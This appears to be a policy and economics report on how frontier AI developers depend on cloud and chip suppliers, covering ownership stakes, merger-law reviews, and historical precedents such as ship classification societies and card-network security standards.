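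The chip could still help OpenAI negotiate with Nvidia. If Nvidia raised its prices, OpenAI could move some inference to Jalapeño and keep its Nvidia GPUs for training. But Broadcom would gain influence as OpenAI used more Jalapeño chips, and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, reportedly makes those too.

Nvidia is also becoming more important to OpenAI as a source of finance. In August it agreed to provide up to $105 billion in financing for an Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing, apparently SB Energy's. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said afterwards that the company continued "to need a lot of Nvidia".

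### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, controls most of the computing that xAI uses. According to Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, the company built the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days inside a former factory in Memphis. Building this fast would let a developer leave a supplier much sooner, but few developers could count on finding a suitable building and enough power.

SpaceX first ran Colossus 2 on gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Environmental and civil rights groups said 27 of the turbines lacked permits, and campaigners later took the company to court. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, has since connected the site to its grid. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt of power, but the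 TVA did not confirm this.

A company can also own compute that doesn't suit its needs. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, partly because of delays in sending data between them. The site's ageing network and mix of Nvidia chips made this harder, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic, which rented Colossus 1, could still use it as a separate site.

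xAI also has to compete with SpaceX's rental customers for GPUs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. xAI doesn't have to negotiate with an outside cloud provider, but it has to persuade SpaceX that using a GPU for Grok is better than renting it out.

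Google DeepMind also relies on its parent for compute. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, including some business use of Google's own models. In a shortage, Google could move some of the other half to DeepMind, or sell less to new cloud customers. Even so, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

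Meta also rents compute, although it owned around 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It began signing large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave late that year. Google and Meta can probably survive the loss of any one cloud provider, but both evidently want compute faster than they can build it.

### Capacity in operation and capacity announced

Only working computers protect a developer if a supplier withdraws next month. An announced campus may help the developer negotiate, because the supplier knows the developer will have other options later, but the developer can't train a model there yet.

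| Company | Running or installed | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly all owned by others | 10 GW at SB Energy's campus, 3.2 GW in Georgia, and other sites |
| Anthropic | About 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, nearly all owned by others | 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027, 0.4 GW in Kentucky, and other sites |
| SpaceX | 1.4 GW installed by June 2026, some of it rented out | 1.7 GW at Colossus 2 |
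| Meta | 1.6 GW at its Hyperion site in October 2026 | 5 GW at Hyperion |

The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it was originally an estimate by OpenAI, a competitor. The order for 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs appears in ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

SpaceX calculates its 1.4 gigawatts by multiplying the number of GPUs it has installed by the power each one draws. That figure can include chips that don't have electricity yet, and Skidmore notes it isn't clear how much of the Memphis capacity is working.

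Planned capacity can also arrive late or not at all. Anthropic warned investors that permits, legal challenges and supply problems could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* describes Stargate as ahead of schedule, but most of the capacity in the right-hand column is still years away.

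### Using several suppliers and several kinds of chips

A developer can also protect itself by dividing its work among several suppliers. This is usually quicker than building data centres and requires less borrowing.

OpenAI uses several clouds but mostly Nvidia chips. Anthropic uses more kinds of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, so losing Amazon then would have been very serious.

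Anthropic told investors that its system for distributing work across different chips took "years of significant investment". Engineers have to adapt the software to each chip, check that the model's answers are still as good, and then make it run efficiently. They have to repeat some of this work for each new model or chip.

Developers don't seem to have published what it costs to move a model to a different chip, but wasted computing might cost more than the engineering. Suppose a developer spends $39 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and moves a fifth of its work to an unfamiliar chip. If 200 engineers spend a year on the move at $1 million each, that costs $200 million. If the developer then wastes 10% of the $7.8 billion a year it spends on the new chips, it loses another $780 million a year. Each year's waste would cost almost four times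 as much as the engineers, so a supplier's leverage depends heavily on how well the developer's software runs on other chips.

Using several suppliers and owning compute protect against different problems. A developer with several suppliers can keep most of its capacity if one of them leaves, but the others may still raise their prices. Owning compute prevents a cloud provider from taking the machines away, but the developer then carries the debt and may be stuck with chips that quickly become outdated. Neither approach helps much if TSMC can't make enough chips or there isn't enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

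### How much would a developer lose if a supplier left?

A simple calculation shows why the size of each supplier matters. Suppose a developer uses 5 gigawatts of compute and one supplier provides 2 of them. The supplier gives 3 months' notice, and the developer needs 12 months to find a replacement. The developer is short of 2 gigawatts for the 9 months in between:

2 gigawatts × (12 − 3) months = 18 gigawatt-months

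The developer would normally use 60 gigawatt-months in a year (5 gigawatts × 12 months), so it loses 30% of a year's computing. If the supplier provides only 0.5 gigawatts, the developer loses 4.5 gigawatt-months, or 7.5%.

Third-party forecasts cited by Epoch AI in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so the total is realistic. The 3-month notice period matches the one in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX. A 12-month replacement time may be optimistic, because Anthropic told investors that it buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

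The example also assumes that:

- the developer starts looking on the day it receives notice
- it has no spare capacity
- the replacement arrives all at once and works as well as the old capacity
- the developer's needs stay the same.

Changing these assumptions can change the result a lot. If the replacement arrived steadily over the 12 months, the developer would have a quarter of it when the old supplier left. The shortage would start at 1.5 gigawatts and shrink to nothing over 9 months, for a total loss of 6.75 gigawatt-months, or about 11% of a year's computing. But if the developer had planned to double its capacity that year, it would also have to delay some of that growth.

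If all the other suppliers were full, the developer might have to wait for someone to build a new data centre. With a 24-month wait, it would go without 42 gigawatt-months of compute if it lost the 2-gigawatt supplier, and 10.5 if it lost the 0.5-gigawatt supplier. Having several suppliers would still limit how much capacity the developer lost, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

But the 2 gigawatts might stay on the market. If the supplier rented them to another developer, that developer might need less capacity elsewhere, and the first developer could try to rent what became available. This wouldn't work if the supplier wanted the machines for its own models, so a supplier that is also a competitor is more dangerous in a shortage.

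Dividing compute among more suppliers reduces each supplier's leverage, but not the amount of compute the developer loses on average over time. If a developer gets 0.5 gigawatts from each of ten suppliers, each can threaten to withdraw only a fifth as much as if it got 2.5 gigawatts from each of two. But with ten suppliers, it is more likely to lose at least one. If every supplier is equally likely to leave, the average loss is the same in both cases.

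### Does a developer with its own compute escape oversight?

Some people want cloud providers to check how their customers train and use powerful models. This oversight could be weaker for developers that own their compute, because they may have no outside cloud provider to check them. Google and SpaceX are useful test cases because each is both a supplier and a developer.

Google Cloud might be able to inspect DeepMind's work more closely than an outside customer would allow. But Google owns both, so Google Cloud would hurt its parent's business by stopping a DeepMind training run. Google could overrule the decision, and the public might never know. An internal review could still catch mistakes, but it couldn't replace an independent one.

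SpaceX leases GPUs to Google and could try to check how Google uses them, but Google could keep sensitive work on its own TPUs. Any developer that uses both its own and rented compute could do the same, so a supplier might see only the work that the developer was willing to show.

SpaceX has even fewer outside checks on its training. Musk says SpaceX can take compute away from Anthropic if Claude harms humanity, but no outside cloud provider could do the same to Grok at Colossus 2. Oversight that relied on suppliers could therefore leave SpaceX supervising a competitor while its own models had no equivalent supervision.

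App stores can still put pressure on a developer that has its own data centres, as Apple did over Grok. But an app store reviews a finished product and can't easily tell how the company trained the model or how employees use it internally. A developer that kept its most powerful model for internal use wouldn't need an app store for it.

The remaining suppliers would struggle to replace a cloud provider's checks. TSMC and the memory makers know roughly how many components a customer orders, and a power company knows how much electricity a site uses. That information could reveal a very large data centre, but not which model was running there or whether the developer had tested it properly.

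By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the AI labs of Google, Meta and xAI had about 3 million H100 equivalents in total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had at least 2.7 million. Checks by outside cloud providers could therefore have missed about half of the computing used by these five developers, because Google, Meta and xAI owned all of theirs except for a little that Meta rented.

Anthropic Direct and Stargate could widen the gap if they reduce the role of the big cloud providers. Landlords and site operators could do some checking instead, but they may know little about AI and have less access to the developer's systems. Strict checks by cloud providers would also give developers another reason to use their own compute. A rule that applied directly to developers, as the EU's AI Act does, would avoid this problem by covering a model wherever the developer trained it.

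## Does dependence turn into ownership?

Klein and colleagues saw common ownership as a remedy for hold-up, but they said little about which company should buy the other. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart answered that question in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and explained why a purchase can do harm.

### When it makes sense to buy a partner

Grossman and Hart start from the fact that no contract covers everything. A cloud contract might fix how many chips a developer gets in 2028 but not which customer goes first if half the chips arrive late. In that case, the owner of the data centre decides. They call this power residual control, and in their theory it is what one company gains by buying another.

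Residual control affects how much each side is willing to invest. A developer might adapt its models to a supplier's chips, and the supplier might redesign a data centre around those models. It is hard to specify in a contract how well either should do this. When something unforeseen happens, the two companies renegotiate, and Grossman and Hart assume that they split the gains from agreeing equally. If a company could keep a fraction *a* of its investment's value without the other's cooperation, it can expect this share of the value:

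a + (1 − a) ÷ 2 = (1 + a) ÷ 2

Suppose the developer's work costs $6 billion and creates $10 billion of value, while the supplier's work costs $3 billion and creates $5 billion. Both are worth doing, and together they would produce a net gain of $6 billion. But each company will invest only if it expects to keep more than 60% of the value it creates, so *a* has to be above 0.2.

| Arrangement | Developer's *a* | Supplier's *a* | Who invests | Net gain |
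|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies with other partners available | 0.4 | 0.4 | Both | $6 billion |
| Separate companies with no alternatives | 0 | 0 | Neither | Nothing |
| Supplier buys developer | 0 | 0.8 | Supplier | $2 billion |
| Developer buys the data centre | 0.8 | 0 | Developer | $4 billion |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the theory's prediction that two companies should stay separate while both have reasonable alternatives. If the alternatives disappear, one should buy the other, and the buyer should be the company that adds more value through work that is hard to specify in a contract. In frontier AI that is probably the developer. Under the theory, developers therefore have a better reason to acquire data centres than cloud providers have to acquire developers, which fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's building programmes.

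A cloud provider that bought a developer would also have trouble keeping what it paid for. It would own the models and the computers, but the researchers could resign, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Grossman and Hart's theory leaves out two practical limits on ownership. A developer may not be able to afford the data centre it should own under the theory, and competition law may stop a supplier from buying a developer even when both want the deal.

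### Who owns what today

The biggest suppliers own large parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but with little formal control.

| Investor and developer | Economic share | Votes | Board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 24% (September 2026) | Cannot appoint directors | None |
| Amazon in OpenAI | About 2%, or 6% once it has paid everything promised (March estimate) | Cannot appoint directors | None reported |
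| Nvidia in OpenAI | About 4% (March estimate) | Cannot appoint directors | None reported |
| Google in OpenAI | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7% (November 2026) | None | None |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% (November 2026) | None | None |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | About 2.6% (March estimate), plus $10 billion of shares in November | Not reported | None reported |
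| Microsoft in Anthropic | About 1.3% (March estimate), plus a smaller purchase in November | Not reported | None reported |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has been shrinking. It was about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring, worth $135 billion according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). It fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that OpenAI's original nonprofit, now a foundation, received 26% in the restructuring. The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, which gives it far more control than Microsoft, although their shares are similar.

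*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) calculated the March estimates from the size of each investment and the developer's valuation at the time. Amazon had paid OpenAI $15 billion of a promised $50 billion. The rest depended on conditions that reportedly might include a stock market listing or the arrival of AGI. Siegler also estimated that SoftBank, whose subsidiary is building a campus for OpenAI, owned about 13% of OpenAI. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia would together own almost half of the company if they completed all their investments.

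Amazon's stake in Anthropic is harder to pin down because Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all of them. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic limits it to 12%, and Amazon can waive this limit but has chosen not to. Amazon can still own 14.7%, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* gives a diluted valuation of about $1,405 billion at $78 a share, which also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. That implies about 18 billion shares, of which Amazon's 1.92 billion would be 10.7%.

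A stake without votes gives a supplier some reason to treat a developer well, but not much. If Amazon raised Anthropic's bill by $1 billion, and Anthropic's value fell by the same amount, Amazon's 14.7% stake would lose $147 million, and Amazon would still be $853 million better off. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Amazon owns a share of the profits but hasn't bought residual control.

### How Anthropic's founders keep control

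Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Amazon and Google hold Class N, which has the same claim on profits but no votes.

Anthropic's seven founders hold, through a company called Founder LLC, a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Financial Express reports that each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through personal holdings, so together they have about 61% (50.1 + 7 × 1.6). They own only around 13% of the company, including their options. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined but has no votes.

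A Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board. Class E shares give employees votes on certain special matters, and thezvi reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Class F share will eventually expire, which would leave the trust with more power.

An investor can have access to a company without having votes. When Amazon invested in Anthropic, it gained the right to be consulted and to advise on significant business issues. It also gained the right to be told first about any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of phase 1 decision* from 2024. This would help Amazon prevent another cloud provider from quietly buying Anthropic. In 2025, Google had no votes, board seat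 or board observer at Anthropic, according to court filings reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

### What the November 2026 listing changed

The listing made Anthropic much harder to buy. At $78 a share, its diluted value was about half of Amazon's $2.79 trillion, so even Amazon would have had to issue a huge number of new shares to pay for it. A buyer would also need the founders' consent, because nobody can outvote them by buying Class A shares.

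But Anthropic's suppliers also owned more of it after the listing. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the public sale. Google and Nvidia bought about $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought the other $6 billion between them. Google's stake rose from about 12.6% to 13.7%. Companies from almost every stage of the AI supply chain, from memory chips to cloud services, now benefit if Anthropic's share price rises.

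The suppliers can also leave more easily. Amazon has to hold its shares for six months to a year, Asianet Newsable reports, but could then sell them on the open market. Class N shares become Class A shares when sold, so the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. A large sale would spread voting power among outside shareholders without threatening the founders' majority.

OpenAI is still private and has continued to raise money from private investors, including in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

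### Buying the company, or just hiring the team

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is the largest full combination so far. The share deal valued the two companies together at about $1.25 trillion. Musk controlled both companies and xAI already had its own data centres, so this wasn't a supplier taking over a dependent customer. The purchase did make SpaceX a supplier, because it began renting those data centres to Anthropic a few months later.

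Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for a reported £400 million, is closer to what the theory describes. DeepMind gained money and computing power, but a developer owned by its supplier can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

Three deals in 2024 brought suppliers much of what a purchase would have, without the company itself:

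- In March, Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its models. It reportedly paid about $650 million.
- In June, Amazon hired the chief executive and other founders of Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology.
- In August, Google rehired the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, who had once worked at Google, along with some of their colleagues. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion, including a licence to the company's models.

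The high cost of training was a common problem for these companies. Adept said it would have had to spend a lot of time raising money to keep building its own models, and Character.AI planned to rely more on models made by others. Dependence led to something like ownership for these developers, which could no longer afford to compete. It fell short of full ownership because the suppliers mostly wanted the developers' staff, and a company can't own people.

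A deal of this kind can still count as a merger. The CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business from Inflection by taking on its team and know-how. It cleared the deal because it didn't consider Inflection a strong competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped its review after the EU's top court ruled that national authorities couldn't ask the Commission to review deals they had no power to review themselves.

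### When does a stake plus a supply contract amount to control?

Merger law applies when one company gains control of another. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* describes the three levels of control that the UK recognises. The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially affect another company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, where one company in practice decides the other's policy. The highest is legal control, which usually means a majority of the votes.

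The CMA's guidance treats more than 25% of the votes as likely to give material influence. The CMA may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It considers board seats, the investor's expertise and any other agreements between the companies. In the Amazon case, the CMA reasoned that a supply agreement could count towards material influence if it created "a relationship of dependency" that let the supplier affect the developer's commercial policy (Competition Intelligence, 2024). This brings UK law close to Emerson's idea that power comes from dependence.

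The EU sets a higher bar, requiring the investor to have gained decisive influence on a lasting basis. The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't gained such influence over OpenAI.

#### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Altman's return. It announced its decision in March 2025, one day after formally opening the inquiry. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. The CMA's *Full text decision* took account of recent changes in the partnership, which by then included the end of Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity.

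UK law treats a move from one level of control to the next as a new merger, but not an increase in control within the same level. Microsoft could therefore invest billions more after 2019, and become much more important to OpenAI, without triggering a review. Nobody had reviewed the 2019 deal either. Joel Bamford, who runs the CMA's mergers work, warned that the CMA's decision to drop its probe concerned only jurisdiction and didn't clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

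Critics suspected political pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The suspicion is understandable, because the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK six weeks before the decision. But Microsoft had also loosened its hold on OpenAI by then.

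#### Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA didn't review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic was still small in Britain. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and that the two companies together didn't supply 25% of any UK market. It therefore didn't have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although it said Amazon's consultation rights could in principle contribute to such influence.

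CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, argued that Amazon couldn't have material influence over Anthropic because its stake was small and the deal wasn't exclusive. The lack of exclusivity does weaken a supplier's leverage, but a developer that is free to use other clouds can still depend heavily on one supplier, as Anthropic did on Amazon's chips at the end of 2025.

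#### Google and Anthropic

The CMA asked for comments on Google's partnership with Anthropic in July 2024. In November it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It did not reach that conclusion about the investor in either of the other two inquiries.

A similar deal today would probably meet the turnover test for review. The threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 at $35 billion. If only 1% of that came from the UK, its UK turnover would be roughly £250 million. Parliament also added a test aimed at large companies buying small ones. It can apply if one company has UK turnover above £350 million and at least a third of a UK market, and the other has some connection with the UK.

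The CMA can't simply reopen the old cases, because it normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public. To investigate again, it would need a new deal or a move to a higher level of control. The government may also narrow the law. In January 2026 it consulted on defining material influence more tightly, to give investors more certainty.

### The US report on AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, looked at the same three partnerships in more detail. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about them, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

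The staff found that the cloud providers had gained large stakes and some shares of revenue, along with consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied between contracts. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The providers could also get sensitive technical and business information that wasn't available to competing developers and cloud providers. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers and limit other companies' access to computing and skilled workers, but they didn't conclude that any partnership was illegal.

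This is partly out of date, because Microsoft has since given up most of its exclusive rights. But developers now owe their investors far more. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026 and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's minimum commitments are about six times Amazon's investment and five times Google's. The suppliers are therefore no longer just getting their own money back as sales, and most of what Anthropic owes them will have to come from its customers or other investors.

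US authorities have been reluctant to break these ties. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first wanted to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the idea in March 2025. Anthropic had told the court that it needed Google's money. The FTC has kept looking at Microsoft, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was questioning competitors about Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses.

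### Inquiries into the cloud market

Competition authorities can also limit suppliers' power without deciding whether a supplier controls another company. The CMA's investigation of the UK cloud market, which finished in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical differences between clouds made switching hard. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for how they treat customers.

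In November 2025 the European Commission began two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital platforms. A gatekeeper, under the Act, is a service that businesses can hardly avoid using. The Commission planned to finish in about a year. It also began a third investigation into whether the Act's rules suit cloud services.

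These inquiries are mainly about ordinary business customers, who can benefit a lot from cheaper data transfers. Cheaper transfers would help a frontier developer much less, because its main difficulties are scarce chips and long purchase commitments. A rule against cloud providers favouring their own AI models would matter more to Anthropic, which sells through those providers' marketplaces. Such rules would restrain suppliers without changing who owns the developers.

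### Do suppliers hold back, or do developers refuse?

Siegler thinks suppliers have avoided controlling stakes only because those would raise "red flags" with regulators. Amazon's behaviour partly supports this, since it could waive its 12% limit and hasn't. Google can also waive its limit of 14.99%, which is just below the 15% at which the CMA may take an interest. Microsoft gave up its non-voting board seat while authorities were examining its partnership.

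But 15% is a common threshold in company law too, so Google's limit may have had nothing to do with the UK. Amazon also asked for consultation rights, which can count towards material influence, and a supplier determined to avoid a merger review probably wouldn't have done that.

Developers' resistance better explains the lack of votes. If Amazon waived its limit and converted every note, it would own nearly a quarter of Anthropic and still have no votes. Anthropic could insist on this because several rich companies wanted to invest in it. Microsoft's share of OpenAI has fallen as OpenAI has sold shares to others. What happened to Inflection, Adept and Character.AI doesn't settle the matter, because these smaller developers had less power to refuse than OpenAI or Anthropic but were also less likely to worry a regulator.

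Suppliers may also see little to gain from control. Infobae reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's total sales. If Microsoft owned OpenAI outright, those payments would become internal transfers and no longer count as revenue, while all of OpenAI's losses would appear in Microsoft's accounts. Rival cloud providers might be less willing to sell OpenAI capacity, and researchers who didn't want to work for Microsoft could leave.

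Developers can refuse a takeover only while other investors will fund them. If demand for AI fell and OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer meet its commitments, a cloud provider might be the only buyer with both the money and a use for the models. Competition authorities would also find it harder to block the purchase, because merger law is more lenient when a company would otherwise fail.

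## Has private control of an essential input become law in other industries?

Private control of an essential input has become law in several industries, but legislators rarely copied the private rule unchanged. Some gave the private body official duties, some replaced it with a public body, and others banned some of its practices. In Hollywood, private control lasted for decades and then faded without becoming law.

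### Ship classification societies

Shipowners in the 18th century needed insurance, and insurers needed to know which ships were likely to sink. In the 1760s, insurers and merchants in London began publishing a register that graded each ship's hull and equipment. Their organisation became Lloyd's Register, the first classification society. These societies write technical rules for ships, survey ships during construction and periodically afterwards, and assign a "class" to those that comply. An owner could refuse a survey, but might then pay more for insurance or be unable to get it.

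Insurers wanted accurate surveys because they paid when a ship sank. Smith (2011) links the classification societies' success in the late 19th century to their measurable economic benefits for insurers, who could now rate each ship individually.

Public anger over overloaded ships led governments to intervene. From 1876, British law required merchant ships to carry a load line, a mark on the hull that shows how low in the water a loaded ship may sit. Owners could choose where to paint it until Parliament fixed the position in the 1890s, partly using tables developed by Lloyd's Register. An international convention in 1930 recommended that classification societies such as Lloyd's Register apply their strength standards as uniformly as possible, according to IMarEST (2024), a professional body for marine engineers.

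*Classification Societies Key Role* (2022), published by the societies' international association, IACS, lists two treaties that recognise their role: SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and a 1988 protocol on load lines. Since 1998, SOLAS has required ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or equivalent national standards.

Countries also have to inspect the ships on their registers, but many lack the staff, expertise or worldwide offices to do it. Treaties let them delegate the work, usually to a classification society, as The Maritime Executive explains. *UK Authorised Recognised Organisations (ROs)* lists six societies that Britain has authorised. The societies therefore supply both the rules and the inspectors. IACS's *Classification societies* (2022) reports that the rules of IACS members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying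 tonnage.

Shipowners choose and pay the society that inspects their ships, which is a well-known weakness of the system. A University of Greenwich blog describes how owners of substandard ships avoid the stricter societies, and refers to "class hopping". The EU tightened its supervision of the societies after the oil tanker Erika, which an Italian society had certified, broke up off France in 1999.

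### The New York Clearing House

New York's banks set up the Clearing House in 1853 to settle the payments they owed one another. During panics, it also lent members "loan certificates", which the other members accepted in place of cash. Banks that wanted these services had to let the Clearing House examine their books.

The Clearing House used this power in October 1907, after a failed stock speculation frightened depositors at banks connected to the financiers F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse. According to Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907*, the Clearing House examined the banks, announced that they were solvent, forced out their managers and offered the banks loans, after which the runs stopped.

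But the panic spread to trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did but held smaller reserves and weren't members of the Clearing House. In 1903 the Clearing House had told trust companies to hold more cash if they settled payments through its members, and most had given up the service instead. The Knickerbocker Trust still used it. On 21 October 1907, its bank announced it would stop settling the Knickerbocker's payments. The next day, depositors withdrew about $8 million in a few hours and the company closed its doors.

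Tallman and Moen explain in *Liquidity Creation Without a Lender of Last Resort* that New York's six largest national banks then acted together as a lender of last resort, although no statute required them to. *Origins of the Federal Reserve System* is more critical, describing the Clearing House's response as slow, selective and insufficient. In 1913 Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act, which created a public lender of last resort.

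Moen and Tallman (1999) point out that output fell less in the panic of 1907 than in other panics of the era, and ask why reform followed this one. They argue that this panic was different because it centred on trust companies, which the Clearing House didn't control. According to Frydman and Hilt's *The Panic of 1907*, New York State also increased the reserves that trust companies had to hold.

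Congress passed a law replacing the Clearing House's emergency lending, mainly because that private body couldn't protect the whole banking system. The Clearing House remained free to settle payments.

### The card networks' security standard

Most shops need to accept card payments, so Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands can set conditions. One is that shops follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the brands developed jointly. For example, a shop must never keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a payment has gone through.

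The brands enforce it through a chain of contracts (Graves, 2008, *Minnesota's PCI Law*). A brand can fine the bank that processes a shop's payments, and the bank usually passes the fine on to the shop. *Private ordering in light of the law* (Morse and Raval, 2012) describes this as a private system for defining good security and monitoring compliance. *Private Disordering* (2011) argues that the strongest party sets the related rules on who pays for fraud, and that losses often fall on whichever party is least able to leave the arrangement, even if that party can't prevent the fraud.

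The contracts also left out the banks that issue cards. A credit union in Pennsylvania reissued more than 20,000 cards after a breach at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, then sued for the cost. A federal court rejected all its claims. The credit union had no contract with BJ's, and the law generally doesn't let a company recover purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness.

In January 2007, the retailer TJX announced that thieves had taken the card data of about 46 million consumers, and several states considered making the card industry's security standard law. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 108--H.F.No. 1758*, enacted that May, copied only the standard's ban on keeping sensitive card data, and required a shop that broke it to reimburse card issuers after a breach. A Texas bill to adopt the whole standard failed the same month, according to InformationWeek's *Stronger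 Credit Card Security Prevails In Minnesota, Fails In Texas*.

California's legislature passed a stricter bill by large majorities, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it. He used the card industry's private control as an argument against the law, saying the industry already "has the contractual ability to mandate the use of these standards" (Schuman, 2007, *Governor Kills California Data Protection Law*). He vetoed a second bill in 2008 for similar reasons.

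SC Magazine's *Schwarzenegger shoots down California data protection bill* reports that credit unions lobbied for the first California bill, while retailers, the chamber of commerce and the bankers' association opposed it. *The Terminator Blows Away Data Breach Bill* reports that banks supported the second. The push for a law came largely from institutions that paid for other companies' mistakes and couldn't recover the money by contract.

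Nevada went further than Minnesota in 2009. The Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* requires any business that accepts cards to follow the current version of the standard, and limits the liability of businesses that comply. Graves had criticised the Texas bill for this approach because it would have let a private organisation change the law by rewriting its own standard. According to FindLaw, Nevada's rule was still in force in January 2025.

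Washington State chose a milder approach in 2010, giving companies a reason to meet the standard without requiring them to. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Certification of Enrollment* (2009), a business isn't liable under the act if it was certified as meeting the standard.

### App stores and the Digital Markets Act

Apple controls how apps reach iPhone users. Developers had to pass its review, use its payment system for digital goods and pay a commission of up to 30%. Google had similar rules in its Play store, although Android users could also install apps from elsewhere.

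App developers' complaints did more than any disaster to bring about the EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022. Spotify complained to the European Commission in 2019 that Apple's rules favoured Apple Music. Epic Games sued Apple and Google in 2020, after they removed its game Fortnite from their app stores for using Epic's own payment system.

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones and let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting those offers. Apple may still take necessary and proportionate security measures, and it checks apps from other stores before iPhones can run them. It can also reject an app from its own store, as it did with Grok. The Act limits Apple's commercial power much more than its ability to police content.

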